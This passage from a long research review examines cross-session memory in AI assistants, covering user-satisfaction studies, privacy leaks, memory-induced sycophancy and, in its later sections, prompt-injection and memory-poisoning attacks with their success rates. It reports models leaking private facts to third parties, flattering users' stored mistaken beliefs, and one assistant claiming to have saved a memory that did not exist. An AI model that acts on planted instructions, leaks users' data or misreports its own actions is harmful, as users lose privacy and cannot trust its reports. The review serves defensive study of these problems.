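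The 7.9 per cent figure understates Luke's performance. Luke was told to reply in one or two sentences, and each moment had about four facts attached, so even a good reply would have left most of them out. On a looser measure, 22 per cent of replies showed any memory of the subject. But brevity doesn't explain all the failures, because Luke invented details about the past in 24 per cent of the replies.

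The researchers then added a separate step that picked out relevant details from the history and gave them to the model as notes before it replied. In 48 cases the notes contained the correct details, but in 37 of those the reply still left them out, so better search wouldn't have fixed those 37.

A stronger model helped more than a longer history. The researchers reran the moments with GPT-5.5, and 53 per cent of replies showed memory of the subject when the model had only the summary, compared with 52 per cent when it had the full history. Dedicated memory systems also helped GPT-4.1-mini. Mem0 raised the share to 58 per cent, and Letta, which lets the model search its own archive, raised it to 57 per cent. No user rated any of these reruns, so they don't show whether satisfaction would have risen.

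People seem to have liked it when Luke did use its memory. In the sessions where users had referred to the past, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher if the reply showed memory of the subject. The model's score on the direct questions had no such relationship with satisfaction. The evidence is thin, since there were only 48 of these sessions, from 16 people, and Luke showed memory of the subject in only 11. The researchers could not randomise which replies did so, and the result is statistically significant in some of their tests but not others.

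The two findings are compatible because those 48 sessions were only about 4 per cent of the total. If turning failure into success raised satisfaction by 0.56 standard deviations in every one of them, the average across all sessions would rise by only about 0.02 standard deviations. So the flat average shows that extra history did little for the typical session, but we can't tell from it how much good memory helps when someone needs it.

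One drawback of bad memory may be that people have to repeat themselves. In sessions that returned to earlier subjects, people who wrote longer messages gave lower ratings, which Sumida and colleagues attribute to the effort of explaining things again. The pattern held after they accounted for the number of turns and the user's mood. But people gave ratings slightly above their own averages in sessions where they explicitly repeated something, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

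Bringing up the past unprompted had no measurable benefit. Most of Luke's unprompted recalls were accurate, but users continued the subject only about 30 per cent of the time, and neither accuracy nor good timing was associated with higher satisfaction. Bad timing may have done harm. When one user said good night, Luke brought up their exhaustion from caring for a sick son. Satisfaction in the eight sessions with a mistimed recall averaged 0.48 standard deviations below the user's norm, though with so few sessions this could be due to chance.

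### How far the diary result goes

The experiment compares a summary with a summary plus more history. It has no condition without memory, so it can't show that memory as a whole is useless. It suggests that people in this setting could do without the details. The summary covered at least half of the relevant facts for only one of the 72 moments, yet people were about as satisfied with the summary alone as with the summary plus more history.

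The experiment used a diary companion, and a kind, vague reply may be good enough for someone describing their day but useless to someone who wants to know why yesterday's fix broke the program. Of the 40 participants, 37 were women, and all were paid to take part, so other users may respond differently. Luke's model was small even for its time. The experiment was large enough to rule out an average effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, but it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

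### Repeated work and long projects

The gains look much larger when every session depends on earlier ones. In *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), 19 volunteers solved problems with an assistant over three consecutive sessions, both with and without memory. They received a set of working preferences, such as seeing pseudocode before code, and had to make the assistant follow them every time.

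On coding tasks, average satisfaction rose from 3.42 out of 5 in the first session to 3.89 in the third with memory, and fell from 3.79 to 2.63 without it. On a mixture of writing, mathematics and coding, it rose from 3.63 to 4.26 with memory and fell from 3.37 to 2.53 without it. The decline without memory contributed more to the final gap than the improvement with it, as one would expect if people get tired of repeating instructions. By the third session, the typical coding conversation took six turns with memory and ten without.

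The study's design exaggerates the everyday benefit, because the volunteers had to insist on their preferences in every session and then rate how well the assistant remembered them. Some also found that restating a preference still worked better than relying on the assistant to remember it. Even so, people who have fixed ways of working could save a lot of effort.

The volunteers' assistant needed very little stored text to do this. After each session the model wrote down what it had learned about the user's preferences. In a larger test with simulated users, these notes averaged 216 tokens after 20 sessions, compared with about 21,700 for the conversations. On medical questions the simulated users got 46 per cent right without memory, 44 per cent when the assistant had the full history and 50 per cent when it had the notes. With the full history, the model often lost track of the conversation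 and produced meaningless replies. The model was Llama 3.3, an older open model, and newer ones may handle long histories better. The notes also worked better than Mem0, whose entries tended to record facts from past answers instead of how the user liked to work. For one small model, though, memory slightly lowered the success rate until the researchers trained the model to write better notes.

Memory also helps when people don't state their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Multi-Agent Architecture with LLM-based Orchestration for Conversational Recommendation* (2026), restoring memory from earlier sessions raised the average fit of recommendations for vague requests from 4.07 to 5.60. In direct comparisons, the version with memory won 57 per cent of the time, lost 33 per cent and tied the rest.

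The best evidence from a working product concerns code. GitHub (2026) gave its coding assistant a memory for facts about a software project, such as which files must change together, and compared results with and without it. Developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's pull requests, or proposed changes, when it had memories and 83 per cent when it did not, according to figures carried by Blockchain News. Positive feedback on its code reviews rose by 2 per cent. Merged changes aren't always good, but developers had a practical reason to reject bad ones. These memories are far narrower than a profile of a person. GitHub limits each one to a single code repository, has the assistant check it against the current code before use, and deletes it after 28 days.

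Agents that operate a phone can likewise learn from earlier attempts. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), an agent with long-term memory completed 50 per cent of single-app tasks on the first attempt and 79 per cent within three attempts. On four-app tasks, it went from 10 to 30 per cent. Extra attempts would help any agent a little, but most of those without long-term memory hardly improved after the first. The agent needs to remember how to do these tasks, and much of that information need not be personal.

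More elaborate memory doesn't always help with long projects. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as buying a camera and then a lens that fits it. The study compared ways of supplying past context but did not test leaving it out. Systems that come close to full marks on the LoCoMo benchmark did poorly on these tasks. Every set-up failed nearly all the group travel plans, where each new traveller's wishes depend on what the others have already booked.

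The clearest gain came in long web-search tasks, where one session could run past 120,000 tokens. A small OpenAI model solved 6 per cent of these tasks with the full history in its window and 28 per cent with a simple keyword search over that history. He et al. report consistent gains in mathematics and physics, but their results don't show them. The same model solved 50 per cent of the physics problems with the full history and between 25 and 45 per cent with the five dedicated memory systems. Keyword search did about as well as the full history on average.

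Memory systems were also slower. The model averaged 74 seconds per step with the full history, 90 to 107 with search, and 99 to 133 with a memory system. Saving tokens doesn't always save time, because writing, searching and rewriting memories also takes time.

When storage is limited, keeping less can help if the system can identify what to keep. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) simulated 20 users with different habits. One might ask for travel tips in passing, while another spends months planning a honeymoon. With room for 200 memories, a system that was told which conversations belonged to long projects retained more of the important facts and answered more questions correctly than one that stored from every conversation. But when a language model had to predict which conversations mattered, the best method did only slightly better than storing from every conversation, and simpler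 methods did worse. The best method also failed to detect when a long project had ended.

### Finding out whether a memory helps

To choose well, a system needs to know what each memory contributes, and ordinary usage records often can't show this. Suppose an assistant has stored "User is vegetarian" but its search never returns the note. Deleting the note would change nothing, so it looks worthless, even though it might have improved every dinner suggestion. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express the problem as a product. For a memory m and a question q:

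U(m | q) = P(m ∈ R | q) × U_R(m | q)

Here U is the benefit of having memory m in the store, P is the probability that m is among the retrieved memories, R, and U_R is the benefit of having m in the context window instead of some other memory. If P is zero, U is zero no matter how large U_R is.

Their solution resembles a drug trial. The software reserves a few places in the window and fills them with memories chosen at random, whether or not the search would have picked them. It then takes the average quality of the answers when m was in one of those places and subtracts the average when it was not. Because the choice is random, easier questions or a better search can't explain the difference, except by luck. With 90 questions and two reserved places, there are 180 places to fill, so each of the 32 memories being tested gets five or six trials.

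Behnam and Wang found that models often don't receive the memories they need. With their test retriever, the model never received 54 per cent of the memories needed for the LongMemEval questions or 67 per cent of those needed for LoCoMo. Mem0 missed 28 per cent, and catching half of those would have meant loading 138 of its 291 stored memories. Partial retrieval helped little on LongMemEval. The model's score stayed near 0.2 until it had every memory a question required, then jumped to 0.73.

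Randomly placing memories in the model's context window gave better estimates of which memories mattered than randomly removing them from the store. Behnam and Wang measured how often each method ranked a needed memory above an unneeded one, where guessing would score 0.5. Random placement scored 0.66, while random removal scored 0.54 because more than half the removals left the model's context unchanged.

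The tests used benchmark questions, and the memories on trial were chosen to include the ones known to be relevant. A working assistant wouldn't know which those were, and the three practical methods tested for choosing candidates found almost none of the needed memories. Random placement also takes space from memories the search would have chosen, so some answers get worse during the trial. A provider could still run a simpler version with real users by withholding a memory at random and recording how satisfied the users were or how often they had to repeat themselves.

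Even a good estimate doesn't settle which memories to keep, because a memory's value depends on the question. On LoCoMo, most of the needed memories mattered to only one of the thirty questions. Such a memory looks almost worthless when averaged over all thirty, but keeping every memory that ever helped would mean keeping nearly all of them. Behnam and Wang could rank memories fairly well for a question they had already tested, with a score of 0.78, but found no way to combine those results into a useful prediction for new questions. They therefore present their method as a way to measure a memory's contribution and don't claim that it can decide which memories to delete.

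## How can past context do harm when nobody is attacking?

Suppose an employee tells an assistant that they have epilepsy and asks whether they can still drive. A month later they ask for help with a letter to their employer requesting different shifts, and the assistant gives the epilepsy as the reason. Nobody has attacked the system, and everything in the letter is true. But the employee mentioned the diagnosis to get advice about driving, and now the employer knows it.

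The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. Under this theory, information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it, so no fact is simply private or public. A doctor needs to know about the epilepsy and a landlord doesn't, but the landlord may need to know the tenant's income. An assistant with a single memory for every part of a person's life has to judge which facts are appropriate to share each time it writes to someone.

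Memories can also do harm by distorting an answer that only the user reads. In both cases, the trouble can come from loading too many memories or from choosing the wrong ones, and loading fewer by default mainly addresses the first problem.

### Facts that reach the wrong person

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell which facts belong in which message. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 facts on subjects such as health, money and relationships. Each person had about 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease, and the model received all the person's facts every time. GPT-5 labelled which facts each message needed and which it should leave out, answering as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed, so the test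 covers fairly clear cases. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, which may have helped its score.

The model wrote each message five times. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
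| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

In one message, a model told a landlord about the user's suspended nursing licence. In another, a model gave the human resources department the case number of a divorce.

Leaks add up as people use the assistant for more tasks. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1 per cent of the facts after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. This measure can only rise, because a recipient can't unlearn a fact, so the increase doesn't mean that the model got worse. Repeating a task also adds leaks, because the model reveals different facts each time. If a fact has probability p of appearing in a message, the probability that it appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5 per cent risk becomes 23 per cent over five attempts.

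Loading more context made the problem worse. When Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the needed facts constant and added more that didn't belong, GPT-5 leaked a growing share of the facts that didn't belong and included no more of the needed ones. It also chose badly among facts on the same subject. It gave a financial aid office 82 per cent of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14 per cent of the financial facts it should have left out, which filtering memories by subject would not have caught.

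Some evidence suggests that better models would help. In a comparison of two Qwen models, the one that reasoned before answering leaked less and included about as many needed facts, whereas telling GPT-5 to be more careful also made it leave out needed facts. Training can help more. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model leaked about 26 per cent of the facts after 48 tasks, but less than 5 per cent when it was trained to judge what suits each setting.

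Improving models in general may not prevent this harm, though. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models which follow stored preferences more closely also apply them more often in messages where they don't belong.

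The newest models rarely state a secret outright when told not to overshare. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the recipient could work it out anyway. For example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The message never mentions diabetes, but a colleague arranging the trip could easily guess.

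The researchers gave models memories that pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble, along with tasks that didn't require the information. Another model read only the finished message and made three guesses at the sensitive fact. When given the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the fact in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but the guesser still identified it in 25, 16 and 16 per cent respectively, after subtracting its success rate when the models had no sensitive memories. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did worse. It named the fact in 15 per cent of cases, and the guesser identified it in 37 per cent.

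The real risk is probably lower than these figures, because the guesser was told to look for private information and a case counted if any of five drafts revealed the fact. GPT-6.1 Sol met all the task's requirements in 95 per cent of replies both with and without the privacy instruction. However, giving the model more time to reason did little to reduce what the guesser could infer.

Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out memories that a task doesn't need, though they didn't test this. A traveller's diabetes may be relevant, however, because they may want a refrigerator in their room. The assistant could ask whether the room has one without saying why, or check with the user before sending the message. These tests used models outside the consumer products, but Jarin and colleagues saw Gemini itself email remembered details to other people.

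### Harmless details that add up

An assistant can also reveal something the user never told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the code they used to book it. In a third, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they show where the user is going, when and why. The assistant might put all of it in a packing list.

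Their benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases like this. The researchers ran them through six memory systems: A-Mem, LangMem, Mem0, MemGPT, MemoryBank and SimpleMem. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, wrote the answers. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. With up to five retrieved memories in the window, the disclosure rate ranged from 5.9 per cent with LangMem to 13.9 per cent with A-Mem. It was 22.9 per cent with the full history in the window and zero without any history.

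The details can come together when the system writes a memory, updates an old one, or retrieves separate memories into the same window. Yang and colleagues designed 96 cases around each of these three stages. Across the six systems, the retrieval cases produced 95 of the 168 disclosures, the writing cases 45 and the updating cases 28. The details may have met at a different stage from the one a case was designed around, but the totals suggest that retrieval deserves the most attention.

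Disclosure rose in all six systems when the model received every stored memory instead of up to five. LangMem's rate was low partly because all three details reached the model only 60 per cent of the time. The links between memories also affected disclosure. When the researchers replaced the shared names and codes that connected the records, but left the service, place and date visible, disclosure fell from 16.4 to 7.7 per cent with A-Mem and from 15.0 to 1.9 per cent with MemGPT.

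Selecting memories more carefully is a hard way to prevent this, because when the system stores a date, it can't know that a later detail will make that date sensitive. Retrieving only one memory eliminated disclosure in A-Mem, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20 to 13 per cent. Having a separate model check the finished answer worked better, removing every A-Mem disclosure without lowering task completion. However, that model knew what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to work out for itself.

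Stronger models did not reliably disclose less. All seven open models tested disclosed information in some cases with every memory system. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed more tasks when it reasoned first, but it also tended to disclose more. None of the seven was a leading model, so the results don't show how the best current assistants would do.

### Memories that intrude on other subjects

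A memory can make an answer worse even if only the user sees it. Someone who asks about headaches might get a reply about how they struggled at school. Pulipaka and colleagues call this cross-domain leakage, and their *PersistBench* tests for it with 200 cases. Each case gives the model a question and a list of memories, most of them unrelated to the question. Another 200 cases test whether a stored belief makes the model agree with the user too readily. The last 100 test whether the model still uses a memory when it should, since a model could avoid the other failures by ignoring memory altogether.

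The memory lists have between 4 and 16 entries. A language model judged the replies, and in a separate check its ranking of eight models largely matched that of human judges. In the first two groups, one bad reply out of three was enough to count as a failure. The researchers tested eight commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and ten open models, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

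| Failure rate | Intruding memories | Excessive agreement | Useful memories missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 98% | 16.5% |

These figures don't show how often the failures happen in everyday use, because the researchers used a search program to find cases that made models fail. People then checked that the cases were realistic. The figures are more useful for comparing models. GPT-4o rarely brought up irrelevant memories, but it failed to make full use of relevant ones in over half the cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, so a model can keep irrelevant memories out of its answers and still use relevant ones.

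The hardest cases are those where a memory seems related to the question but isn't. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the lists of memories between cases, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer. The models still had irrelevant memories, but these no longer seemed related to the question, so the number of memories was not the main cause of the failures.

That makes automatic selection difficult. Pulipaka and colleagues tried loading only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. At the strictest setting, intrusions fell from 50 per cent to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent. Having a language model choose the memories was a better compromise, with intrusions falling to 31 per cent and failures to use a helpful memory rising from 19 to 27 per cent. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao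 and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller reduction, averaging 8.8 percentage points across seven models, from sorting the memories under subject headings.

### Agreeing with what the user once said

Memory-induced sycophancy occurs when a stored belief or personal detail leads the model to agree with the user instead of answering objectively. The user may not have mentioned the belief in the current conversation. In PersistBench, this was by far the most common failure. Models failed much less often without the memories, so their general tendency to flatter people doesn't fully explain the failures. Using a language model to choose memories barely helped, and Hannoon and colleagues' subject headings lowered the average failure rate only from 96.5 to about 95 per cent.

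Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recalling Too Well* that keeping less of a conversation can make a model more likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed such a belief, then asked a model a related question. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history. On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 per cent of the time when it had the whole conversation. With memories extracted by three commercial systems, it switched 18 per cent of the time with Zep, 34 per cent with MemOS and 41 per cent with Mem0. Mem0 supplied the least text, an average of 47 tokens.

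This happened because the systems tended to store the user's claim without the assistant's correction. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief or argued against it. But when the user admitted the mistake, the switching rate fell from 42 to 7 per cent, because the system recorded the change of mind.

The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2 switched about 1 per cent of the time with the full conversation and 3 to 4 per cent with extracted memories. Memory also corrected 72 to 87 per cent of the model's wrong moral answers when the user's stored belief was right. Better selection could therefore fix much of this problem. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's side of the conversation when creating memories, and also by storing a summary of the exchange.

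### Stale and mistaken memories

Some memories are wrong from the start, and others become wrong later, like a note about a cough that has since cleared up. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a memory no longer applies, conflicts with better evidence or was never evidence. In one example, the user remembers learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. If that memory is in the context window when the user asks whether it's true, the model may repeat the mistake.

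In a preliminary test, researchers added a mistaken memory just before a factual question, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56 to 40 per cent. Because a single bad memory can do this, the amount of context loaded matters less than whether the system detects the mistake, though a larger store does leave more old notes to keep up to date.

Better models could use dates, prefer newer statements and check factual claims against other sources, but they can't detect every change in someone's life. If a vegetarian starts eating meat and never mentions it, the stored note about their diet will look as reliable as before. The system would have to ask the user or let old notes expire.

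### Support at the wrong time

The diary companion mentioned a user's sick son when the user said good night, which was accurate but badly timed. Timing matters more after a mental-health crisis. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran 14,256 simulations based on the donated chat histories of 22 people for *Remembering Is Not Enough*. In two-thirds of the simulations, after 30 ordinary sessions, the simulated user had an anxiety crisis or disclosed self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The assistant had memory throughout. The researchers worked with mental-health professionals to judge whether its later advice suited the user's stage of recovery.

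When simulated users later returned to the crisis, 7.4 per cent of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3 per cent in comparable calm stretches. For example, it urged long-term plans on someone who still needed help calming down. Premature advice was most common when the user's recovery had stalled. The assistant also left out support that the clinicians expected, usually following up or planning next steps. Even when users raised the crisis again, it did so in 31 per cent of sessions about suicidal thoughts, 38 per cent about self-harm and 67 per cent about anxiety. It was openly unhelpful in about 2 per cent of sessions.

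The study measured when the assistant gave advice, not when it recalled past context, and didn't test a version without memory, so it can't show that memory caused the mistakes. Loading less context might reduce some unwelcome reminders, but an assistant that doesn't know about last week's crisis can't follow up on it. A better model would need to use what it remembers while also considering how the person is now. Premature advice became less common when users brought up the crisis again themselves, perhaps because the assistant had newer information about how they were doing.

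### Answers shaped by an unseen profile

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. ChatGPT said it had added the sign partly because he had mentioned being there before. He also had to restart an experiment on whether a model could work out where he had taken a photograph, because ChatGPT could have taken his location from old chats.

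Willison had been comfortable with saved memories because he could read the notes and delete any that got in the way. But OpenAI then added a profile that went into every new chat without his seeing it. When he got ChatGPT to print it, he thought it was a fairly sensible summary, but he still wanted to choose what the model used. He suggested limiting memory to a project, and OpenAI made that possible three months later.

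Better selection would have kept the sign out of the picture, but it wouldn't fully answer his objection. Two people can enter the same prompt and get different answers because of information neither can see. The profile's influence may be even harder to notice if the model uses it more skilfully. A temporary chat without access to memory avoids this problem, but people will only think to use one if they already suspect their profile is affecting the answer.

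## How does more memory widen the damage from manipulation?

Memory can increase the damage from a prompt injection by giving the assistant access to more information and by making the effects last longer. A manipulated assistant can disclose any past context that it has loaded or can fetch. This kind of attack usually ends with the conversation, though nobody can take back the stolen data. The assistant can also store a false entry, which can affect conversations months later and remains a problem until somebody removes it or it drops out of use.

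### What a manipulated assistant can disclose

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that data theft requires all three of these conditions: the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. An assistant that can't send anything out, for example, can only show the private data to its owner. But it's easy to overlook ways an assistant can send data out, such as loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or showing the user a link to click. An email account can meet all three conditions by itself, since it holds private messages, receives mail from strangers and sends mail.

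Cross-session memory can meet the first condition in any conversation by adding private information. When someone opens a new chat to summarise a recipe page, their job, home town and health problems may already be in the context window, alongside text written by a stranger. Without memory, the only private information they bring to the chat is what they type.

An assistant that fetches memories on demand loads less context but can still reach just as much. In one of Willison's examples, a web page contains instructions to retrieve the user's private data and email it to the attacker, so the data doesn't have to be in the context window when the assistant reads the page. The exposure is smaller if the software searches memory only once, using just the words the user typed, because a hidden instruction then can't trigger another search. The attacker gets at most the passages already loaded.

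Willison says vendors have usually responded to reported thefts by blocking the route the attacker used to send data out. This can work well, but the assistant still holds as much data as before, so anyone who finds another route can get the same data.

### From editing the store to planting a document

Planting a false memory requires untrusted content and an assistant that writes memories, but not a way to send data out. The memory can then carry the attacker's instruction into a later chat that contains no other untrusted content, as in the Trojan Hippo attack. This defeats the precaution of reading unfamiliar web pages in one chat and handling email in another so that neither meets all three conditions for theft. *PerMIT* (2026) concludes that defences which check one turn at a time are therefore insufficient.

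Early research assumed an attacker with more access than most attackers would have. In AgentPoison, from 2024, the attacker put entries into an agent's memory or knowledge base, and the agent retrieved them when a request contained a trigger the attacker had chosen. In MINJA, from 2025, the attacker only had to send the agent queries. The agent saved faulty reasoning from these exchanges and later retrieved it for other users. *SMSR* (2026) gives success rates of 62.6 per cent for AgentPoison and about 98 per cent for MINJA, but the two aren't comparable because the MINJA figure measures only whether the entry was planted.

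*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) considers both attacks impractical because the attacker would need the user's login to reach the store or the agent. This objection is strong for a personal assistant but weaker for a company's agent whose users share a memory. A third attack, MemoryGraft, used a harmless-looking file instead. Its 10 poisoned entries made up 9 per cent of a 110-entry store but 48 per cent of what the agent retrieved.

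### Getting an assistant to store a false memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka and colleagues, May 2026) tests an attacker who controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. The attacker has no access to the memory store and takes no part in later conversations, but tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. Pulipaka and colleagues call this sleeper memory poisoning because the entry may do nothing until a later request brings it up. For the attack to work, W must write the false entry, R must retrieve it in a later conversation, and G must act on it.

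The researchers paired 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings, code and patents, with false memories. In 500 pairs, the memory was about a preference, a belief or a personal detail, such as a favourite brand or an invented criminal conviction. In the other 200, it was a standing instruction for an agent, such as sending every backup to an outside address. They tested six models in two setups, one where the model answering the user wrote the memory itself and one where a separate memory manager read the conversation and selected what to store.

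| False memories stored | Beliefs and preferences, model writes | Beliefs and preferences, manager writes | Agent actions, model writes | Agent actions, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
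| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The researchers had optimised the attack that produced these figures. A cruder attack from earlier research succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against the GPT and Claude models, but it still planted between 37 and 79 per cent of the entries when the other three models wrote their own memories.

A separate manager lowered the rate in every row, because the attack succeeded only if the first model repeated the false information in its answer and the manager then selected it for storage. The most vulnerable manager stored 2.6 times as many false entries as the most resistant one.

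Claude was the hardest to fool and the most likely to warn the user. When it wrote its own memories and saved nothing from an attack on beliefs or preferences, it openly refused 42 per cent of the time. The other models did so less than 5 per cent of the time and usually answered the question without comment. Ignoring the hostile instruction without telling the user protects the assistant's memory, but the user doesn't learn that the document is hostile and may open it again in a less careful assistant.

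Some of the differences come from the software around the model. The researchers imitated each provider's system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents, then swapped these between models. GPT-5.5 stored 97 per cent of the false memories in the ChatGPT-style set-up, 3 per cent in the Claude-style one and 1 per cent in the Gemini-style one. Claude stored 36 per cent in its own set-up and 77 per cent in ChatGPT's. A provider may therefore be able to prevent many of these attacks without retraining its model. However, the researchers tested the swapped set-ups only against attacks. GPT-5.5 may have improved partly because it used an unfamiliar memory tool less often, in which case it would also store fewer legitimate memories.

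The researchers then tried 25 attacks on each of four live products, checking only whether the product stored the false memory. ChatGPT and Claude each stored it 24 times, Kimi 22 times and Gemini 16 times. The attacks had all worked in the laboratory already, so the results show that the laboratory set-up resembled the products, not that 96 per cent of attacks on ChatGPT or Claude succeed. Gemini sometimes replied that it couldn't form memories, or claimed to have saved one that didn't appear in its settings.

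### When the false memory comes back

To test retrieval and use, the researchers put 400 false memories into stores alongside harmless ones and began new conversations without the original document. Half the new requests were related to the false memory. A second language model chose which memories to load. To measure use, the researchers made sure the false memory was in the context window, then checked whether it influenced the answer or whether the agent carried out or attempted the planted action.

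| Range across the six models | Retrieved, related request | Used once loaded, related request | Retrieved, unrelated request | Used once loaded, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and preferences | 90–95% | 42–85% | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Agent actions | 94–98% | 60–89% | 13–18% | 6–17% |

The false memories worked best when they looked like useful background. For example, a model planning meals should normally take a stored health condition into account. Nothing in the entry shows that the user never mentioned the condition, so following the false memory can look like good personalisation.

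The paper's headline figure of 60 to 89 per cent is the rate at which agents acted on a memory once it was loaded for a related request. The abstract in the conference listing describes the figure as a share of successful injections, which makes the whole attack sound more reliable than it was.

Memories designed to make an agent send data out were among the hardest to plant, but once loaded, they were the kind agents were most likely to act on. Across related and unrelated requests, Claude acted on them 44 per cent of the time and Gemini 67 per cent. One successful planting could therefore lead to repeated data thefts.

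How far a false memory spread depended on the retrieval method. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested similarity search on stores of 40 to 60 memories. For unrelated requests, loading the five closest memories brought in a false belief or preference 3 to 6 per cent of the time, and loading fifteen raised this to between 34 and 44 per cent. Planted instructions to an agent were retrieved at least 98 per cent of the time in both cases, even for unrelated requests. The researchers think this happened because instructions to an agent resemble one another. The harmless memories were mostly about the user's life, so a planted instruction might be retrieved less often from a store full of work notes.

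### One false memory over 50 conversations

The GPT-5.5 figures for agent actions show how these rates combine. Suppose a user gives the assistant one hostile document and then has 50 more conversations, 5 of them related to the false memory. A separate manager writes the memories, so the chance of storage is 46.5 per cent. The chance of retrieval is 96 per cent for a related request and 13 per cent for an unrelated one. Once the entry is loaded, the chance that the agent acts on it is 79 per cent for a related request and 13 per cent for an unrelated one. The expected number of affected conversations is:

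0.465 × (5 × 0.96 × 0.79 + 45 × 0.13 × 0.13) ≈ 2.1

If the software always loaded every memory, both retrieval rates would be 100 per cent:

0.465 × (5 × 0.79 + 45 × 0.13) ≈ 4.6

Nearly all the increase comes from unrelated conversations, where the expected number rises from about 0.35 to 2.7. For related conversations it rises only from 1.76 to 1.84, because the selecting model would have retrieved the entry almost every time anyway. Loading less memory therefore helps mainly by keeping an attack out of unrelated conversations, and does little to stop it in conversations on the subject it was written for.

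The averages hide a wide split. More than half of these users would have no affected conversations, because the manager would never store the entry. When it did, the user could expect about 4.6 affected conversations with selection and 9.8 without it. (The two figures of 4.6 are a coincidence.)

The calculation assumes the three stages are independent. If the entries that get past the manager are also the ones agents find most convincing, the true number would be higher. It also assumes that nobody deletes the entry and that the agent doesn't copy it into new memories. The retrieval rates are a little uncertain too, because an appendix to the paper gives 98 and 19 per cent instead of 96 and 13, which would raise the first result from 2.1 to 2.3.

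Pulipaka and colleagues also report end-to-end rates, which count an attack only if the same false memory passed all three stages. When a model selected the memories for GPT-5.5 agent actions, 65 per cent of attacks succeeded on related requests and 2 per cent on unrelated ones. When every memory was loaded, the rates were 62 and 11 per cent. At these rates, about 4 of the same 50 conversations would be affected with selection and about 8 without.

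These totals are higher mainly because GPT-5.5 stored 79 to 85 per cent of the false memories in the end-to-end tests, compared with 46.5 per cent in the example. Once stored, the memories had an effect at similar rates. With selection, 82 per cent affected a related request in the tests and 76 per cent in the example. With everything loaded, the figures were 78 and 79 per cent. Assuming independence therefore makes little difference here, and loading everything roughly doubles the number of affected conversations by either method.

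### Copies and competition

A false memory can spread within the store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) put one hostile instruction into something an agent read during its first task, then gave the agent a series of ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five memory systems. In 30 to 71 per cent of runs, depending on the memory system, an optimised attack achieved its aim at least once in later sessions.

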